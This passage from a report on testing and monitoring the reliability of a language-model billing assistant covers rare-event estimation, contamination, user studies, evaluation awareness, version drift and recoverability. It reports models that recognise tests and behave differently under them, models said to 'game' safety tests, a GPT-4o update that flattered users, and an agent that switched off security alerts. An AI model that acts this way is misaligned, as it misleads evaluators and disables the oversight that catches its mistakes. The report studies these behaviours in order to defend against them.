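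This version has the same weakness. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, the few examples that turn up get enormous weights and make the estimate unstable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searching for rare inputs with importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest failures and returns an estimate of zero, which a company could easily mistake for evidence that the model is reliable.

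*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the altered model. The original model writes several partial answers, and the remaining computation is shifted towards those that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal signals. A company that rents a model from its developer generally can't see these signals, so for most deployers the practical form of importance sampling is the simple one, which uses kinds of dispute and their known shares.

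### Forecasting from the worst cases in a test

Another approach estimates how bad the worst question will be when a model is asked far more questions than were tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each question's chance of producing a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Even when these probabilities are small, a failure can be likely over many questions. If a million customers each ask a question with a one in a million chance of failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

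The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as record floods, suggests that these scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing the worst question and a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing the tenth-worst. The tenth-worst of 1,000 questions is an estimate of the worst of 100. If p is the probability of failing the worst question, going from 100 questions to 1,000 therefore multiplies −log p by 0.75. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in questions multiplies it by 0.75 again. The model would then fail the worst of 10,000 questions about 0.6%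 of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2% of the time.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to draw out instructions. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 questions and compared them with the results on up to 90,000. The forecast of the worst question's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while the forecast from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72%.

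The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error this large changed them very little in absolute terms, but the error would still matter to a company expecting millions of conversations.

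Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers with access to the model can calculate directly. A wrong answer about a late fee can take countless forms, so the billing company would have to run each question many times. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking 10,000 questions at least 100 times each. The forecasts were closer in this test, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten. They were also right 75% of the time about whether the worst question would draw out instructions in more than half of its runs.

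The method assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as later use and that the test is large enough to reach the extreme tail. A forecast based on ten questions is also sensitive to which ten the test happened to include. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. A company with suitable data can use the forecast as a useful warning that a fault will appear at scale, but because of these errors it can't replace an upper bound in a reliability claim.

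### Failure rates too low to test

Littlewood and Strigini asked what to do when the required failure rate is even lower. Their best-known example is the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the requirement isn't absurd. But by the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

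Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long testing, because the returns diminish. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less.

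They also considered redundant designs and evidence of good engineering practice. Each supports somewhat stronger claims, and combining them helps, but they concluded that the combination often still fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. A system could then go into service with limited confidence or stay out of service, or its owners could openly accept a less demanding requirement.

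Since then, other writers have often credited the paper with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after 20 years, denies that the earlier paper set one. What testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini also answer engineers who reject probabilities for design faults altogether and prefer better working practices. They argue that choosing between practices still requires asking which would lead to fewer accidents.

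Faster computers have made much longer tests possible, but the 2011 article argues that this shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment and the oracle are completely trustworthy. This applies strongly to language models. A company can simulate three million billing conversations to look for privacy failures that happen once in a million, but it will need one model to play the customers and another to mark the results. If the simulated customers never include a father and son with the same name and address, the test can't find a fault that only such customers trigger, however long it runs.

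Past success also guarantees less than people tend to assume. By the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, a system that has passed n independent tests without failure has a chance of

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

of passing the next n, which is only slightly more than 50%. After 30,000 conversations without a disclosure, the billing company should give itself about even odds of getting through another 30,000. The calculation starts from complete ignorance, and good evidence about the design would justify better odds.

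For disclosures, the company can get that evidence by limiting which data the assistant can access. If separate software opens only the logged-in customer's account, the assistant can't reveal anyone else's details, whatever it writes. The company then has to verify a short, conventional program that checks logins, which is far easier than showing through test conversations alone that a language model will withhold private details a million times in a row.

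## Whether test results carry over to use

A company can test its billing assistant on 1,500 real disputes, grade every answer accurately, calculate an upper bound on the failure rate below 2.5%, and still see a higher rate after launch. The calculation assumes the assistant will handle similar conversations after launch and respond to them as it did in the test. That assumption fails if the model saw the test questions in training, if customers leave out details that the test included, if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if someone changes the software afterwards.

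### Test questions in the training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where copies of benchmark questions and answers circulate. Training makes the text that a model sees more probable, so a model that has seen a question with its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Researchers call this contamination. If a share c of the questions leaked, and the model gets a share m of those right and a share a of the others, its score is

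(1 − c)a + cm.

Suppose 20% of the test questions leaked into the model's training data, and the model gets 98% of those right but only 70% of the rest. It scores 75.6% overall, while a deployer with new questions can expect 70%. A larger test with the same share of leaked questions would narrow the margin of error but still overstate accuracy by about 5.6 percentage points.

Even a developer can be wrong about which test questions its model was trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the model's training data included the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but none of its other questions. Anthropic then corrected this, because the training data had also included the public test questions. It replaced the chart of public test scores with results on a semi-private set that it had not used in training. A buyer could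 not have spotted the problem from the original chart.

Agents that can search the web may also find answers during the test, as they did on GAIA. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports rerunning 11 problems with the leaked answers removed, and the model still answered eight correctly. This was fairer than marking all 11 wrong, since the model evidently didn't need the leaks to solve most of them.

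The usual remedy is to keep the test questions from developers. In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on withheld data. According to NIST's road map (2026), outside organisations contribute original datasets and tasks, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in an environment that keeps the data private. NIST plans to publish each score with a measure of uncertainty.

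A good AITE score is therefore much less likely to reflect memorised answers than a good score on a public benchmark. But the programme started with only three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes all three as image analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they provide no direct evidence about billing disputes. Developers can also choose not to take part.

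NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually. A company could then contribute its own disputes and learn how leading models handle them, although it would still have to test the complete assistant, including its instructions and documents. Until then, the company's private records are a good substitute. Its contract with the developer should forbid training on the test conversations, because such training could contaminate later tests.

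### Real users and simulated ones

A test on new questions can still leave out the people who will use the system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared how three models performed alone with how members of the public performed when using them. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to respond to medical scenarios as if they had happened at home. Participants chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might be relevant.

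Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search. They collected 600 responses from each group.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the people using a model, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs.

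The conversations show where some of the information was lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer, and with GPT-4o they did so in about half or more of such conversations. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions they then listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were evidently not very good at picking out the right suggestions.

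The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from 94.9% to below 34.5% may exaggerate the effect of involving people. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more when working alone would have had more chances to be right. Scores for choosing a course of action don't have this problem, because everyone had to pick one option, and those scores fell less.

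Bean and colleagues also checked whether medical exam questions would have predicted these results. The models' accuracy on 236 questions about the same conditions was largely unrelated to how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Tests with simulated patients were little better at predicting how real people would do. When GPT-4o played the patient, it chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both higher than the rates for real people. When simulated patients chose the right course 10 percentage points more often on one scenario than on another, real people did so only about two or three points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real results. These estimates are imprecise because there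 were ten scenarios per model.

The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did, so nine of the ten conversations added little information. This is a reason to be careful with benchmarks such as *τ-bench*, in which a model plays the customer. A real airline passenger may forget the booking number or misunderstand the answer.

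The study took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Its participants were also not ill. A deployer therefore can't take its percentages as estimates for a current product, but it can copy the design. The billing company could give 300 customers a dispute with a known answer, let half use the assistant and half the existing help pages, and ask each customer how much they owe. A wrong answer counts as a failure even if the right amount appeared in the conversation.

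### Models that recognise a test

Developers have reported that their models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported this about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025. Later that month, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of safety tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company said it didn't trust the results to represent real situations because the model had recognised the tests so often (quoted in Willison, 2025).

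Recognition does no harm by itself. It distorts a failure rate only if the model recognises tests more often than it mistakes real use for a test, and also behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Let r be the share of test conversations that the model treats as a test, and u the share of real conversations that it treats as one. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it believes it is being tested, and f₀ its failure rate otherwise. If the conversations are the same in every other respect,

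failure rate in the test − failure rate in use = (r − u)(f₁ − f₀).

Suppose the billing assistant treats 70% of test conversations and 10% of real ones as tests. It fails in 1% of the conversations it treats as tests and 4% of the others. Its failure rate will then be 1.9% in testing and 3.7% in real use. The company would accept the assistant because the test result is below the 2.5% limit, and testing more conversations would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. If the assistant instead failed more often in conversations it treated as tests, the test would overstate its failure rate in real use.

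Developers find r hard to measure. Many count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two Claude models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
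|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Anyone who looked only at the first row would conclude that the newer model recognised fewer tests. The second row doesn't measure r directly either, because the question itself may prompt the model to think of a test.

Researchers have tried to detect from a model's internal signals whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But the two kinds of prompt differ in many ways, so this doesn't establish that a model recognised any particular prompt as a test.

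To get around this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether existing methods could predict the symbol from the model's internal signals. None predicted it reliably, even though the model was responding to fairly obvious cues.

Their results also suggest that recognition extends beyond safety tests. Before this training, the model's reasoning described the prompt as a test question in 34.5% of MMLU runs, compared with 7.5% on a collection of real conversations. Multiple-choice questions are easy to recognise because users rarely include four possible answers when they ask a question.

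Newer systems appear to recognise tests more often. Anthropic examines its models' internal signals during automated safety audits, and a judge decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the judge found this in 32% of audits for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, which is the f₁ − f₀ that readers need. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a similar lack of estimates for Google's model, which showed much higher awareness, with evidence in both directions about its effect. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had also come close to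 American ones in recognising tests, after starting near zero only months before.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. They also cite research on open models in which similar edits had at most small effects on the models' answers.

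OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the comparison that is most useful for a deployer, because it includes real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explains that two OpenAI researchers compared results from a test of whether models follow warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being tested appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

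The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized it as a test. Models that correctly inferred that they should respect the warning succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate was only 22.8% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. The researchers acknowledge that they could only roughly match the tests to real cases, so some of the difference may come from the cases.

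Most of this evidence concerns safety tests, where a guess about the evaluator's purpose can change which response seems right. The effect on a billing assistant may well be small, because the correct late fee is the same whether or not the question is a test. To check, the company can rewrite some real disputes as tidy exam questions, compare the failure rates on the two versions, and then compare both with the rate in a sample of conversations after launch. Using real messages makes a test harder to recognise. The simulated replies from software tools also need to be realistic, because OpenAI has found that inconsistencies in them can reveal a test even when the conversation is real.

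### Changes to the system after the test

Even a perfectly realistic test applies only to the version of the service the company tested. That version includes the parts named in the billing claim and also routing, the rules that decide which model or server handles each message. Zhao lists routing among the parts of a service that can drift.

Suppose a developer sends 30% of messages to a smaller model that fails 4% of the time and the rest to a larger one that fails 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.9%. If the developer later sends 60% to the smaller model to save money, the rate rises to 2.8%, although neither model has changed.

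Developers have noticeably changed their services before. Zhao cites 2023 research by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart. OpenAI later had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a strongly critical forum post, attributes the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If that is right, an update that scored well with users made the service less dependable.

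The deployer can cause a failure too. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the model presents as current and a technician follows. Each part appears to have worked, so testing the model alone would not reveal the problem. The published score may even come from a configuration that no customer can use, as with the on-device model in the earlier audit.

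### Releasing and monitoring a new version

To protect itself, a company can first record which version of each part it tested, and when. If the developer offers a version of the model that it promises not to update, the company should use that one. Otherwise, it can ask the model the same small set of questions every day and investigate if the answers change more than they usually do between runs.

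Before switching to a new version, the company can replay a sample of real conversations through it and compare the answers with the old ones. The blogger ngloverr describes OpenAI's version of this method, called Deployment Simulation, which replays 1.3 million de-identified conversations through a model before its release. According to the blog, the models can hardly distinguish this test from real use.

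Replaying takes little staff time because staff need to read only the answers that differ in substance. If the two versions disagree on 60 of 1,000 disputes, staff can read those 60 and count how many the new version gets wrong. This gives the change in the failure rate but not the rate itself, since both versions may make the same mistake on some of the other 940.

Replaying recorded conversations can test only one reply at a time. If the new version of the model asks for an invoice number where the old one quoted a fee, the customer's recorded response no longer makes sense, and the rest of the conversation can be tested only with live customers.

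The company should therefore give the new version to a small share of customers first, and have staff read every conversation. Suppose the old version failed 1% of the time, and the company decides to withdraw the new one if it finds seven or more failures in the first 300 conversations. If the new version also fails 1% of the time, the company has only about a 3% chance of withdrawing it by mistake. If it fails 3% of the time, the company has about an 80% chance of withdrawing it. If the company released it to everyone at once, there would be many more failures before staff had read enough conversations to notice the problem.

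After the full release, staff should keep marking a random sample instead of relying on complaints. At 100 conversations a week, they will have another 300 every three weeks. Applying the same rule to each batch of 300 for a year gives about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm if the failure rate stays at 1%. Staff should therefore investigate an alarm before withdrawing the system.

The company also needs to record how many conversations took place, because a count of failures can be misleading on its own. Pan and colleagues analysed reports of test drivers' self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019:

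| Company | Times a car left autonomous mode | Times per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Its rate seemed to fall slightly over time, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the decline from zero after allowing for how unevenly the events were spread. Similarly, if a billing company's complaints double while its conversations quadruple, its complaint rate halves.

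Finally, the company should decide in advance which changes require a new assessment. Zhao recommends light monitoring between full assessments, since repeating the whole test for every small edit would be expensive. How much the company needs to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a change in routing | Repeat the full test |
| An edit to the written instructions | Replay real conversations, then repeat the full test if the answers change substantially |
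| A new tariff in the document collection | Test disputes that involve the tariff, including ones where the old tariff still applies |
| A new group of customers | Update the operational profile and test any kinds of dispute that the old sample left out |
| A new judge or new marking instructions | Mark the stored answers again |

The last change doesn't affect the assistant, so the company needs no new conversations for it. The billing claim still expires on its set date even if nobody reports a change, because small edits can add up and customers' questions change over time.

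### Undoing an agent's mistakes

If an assistant can take actions as well as answer questions, the company also has to know how much damage the assistant can do before someone stops it, and how much of that damage the company can undo. Pan and colleagues call this recoverability. They suggest measuring the time taken to detect a failure, the time taken to recover from it, and how often attempts to restore the earlier state succeed.

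Let n be the number of wrong actions per hour, t the hours before someone stops the agent, L the loss from each action and v the share of the losses that the company can recover. The total loss is

n × t × L × (1 − v).

Suppose an update causes a billing agent to send six wrong refunds of $50 an hour. If staff stop it after an hour and recover 90% of the money, the company loses $30. If they notice after three days and recover half, it loses $10,800. The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases, so a test that measured only the failure rate would not distinguish them.

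An agent may also interfere with the systems that detect its mistakes. Infobae describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every consequential action through separate software that the agent can't disable. Depending on the risk, this software can record, pause or block the action, or ask a person to approve it.

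The company should test these controls before launch. An engineer can make the agent issue wrong refunds in a copy of the account system, then measure how long staff take to notice and whether they can restore every account. Pan and colleagues caution that most research on recovery uses simulated tasks or faults the researchers created, so nobody yet knows how much such controls improve reliability in real use.

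The company can reverse a wrong entry in an account, but it can't undo the disclosure of one customer's details to another. Pan and colleagues advise starting with tasks that a person must confirm, and requiring approval for irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice. For letters, it may be enough for the system to hold each one for a few hours before sending it, so that staff have time to find a mistake and cancel the letter.
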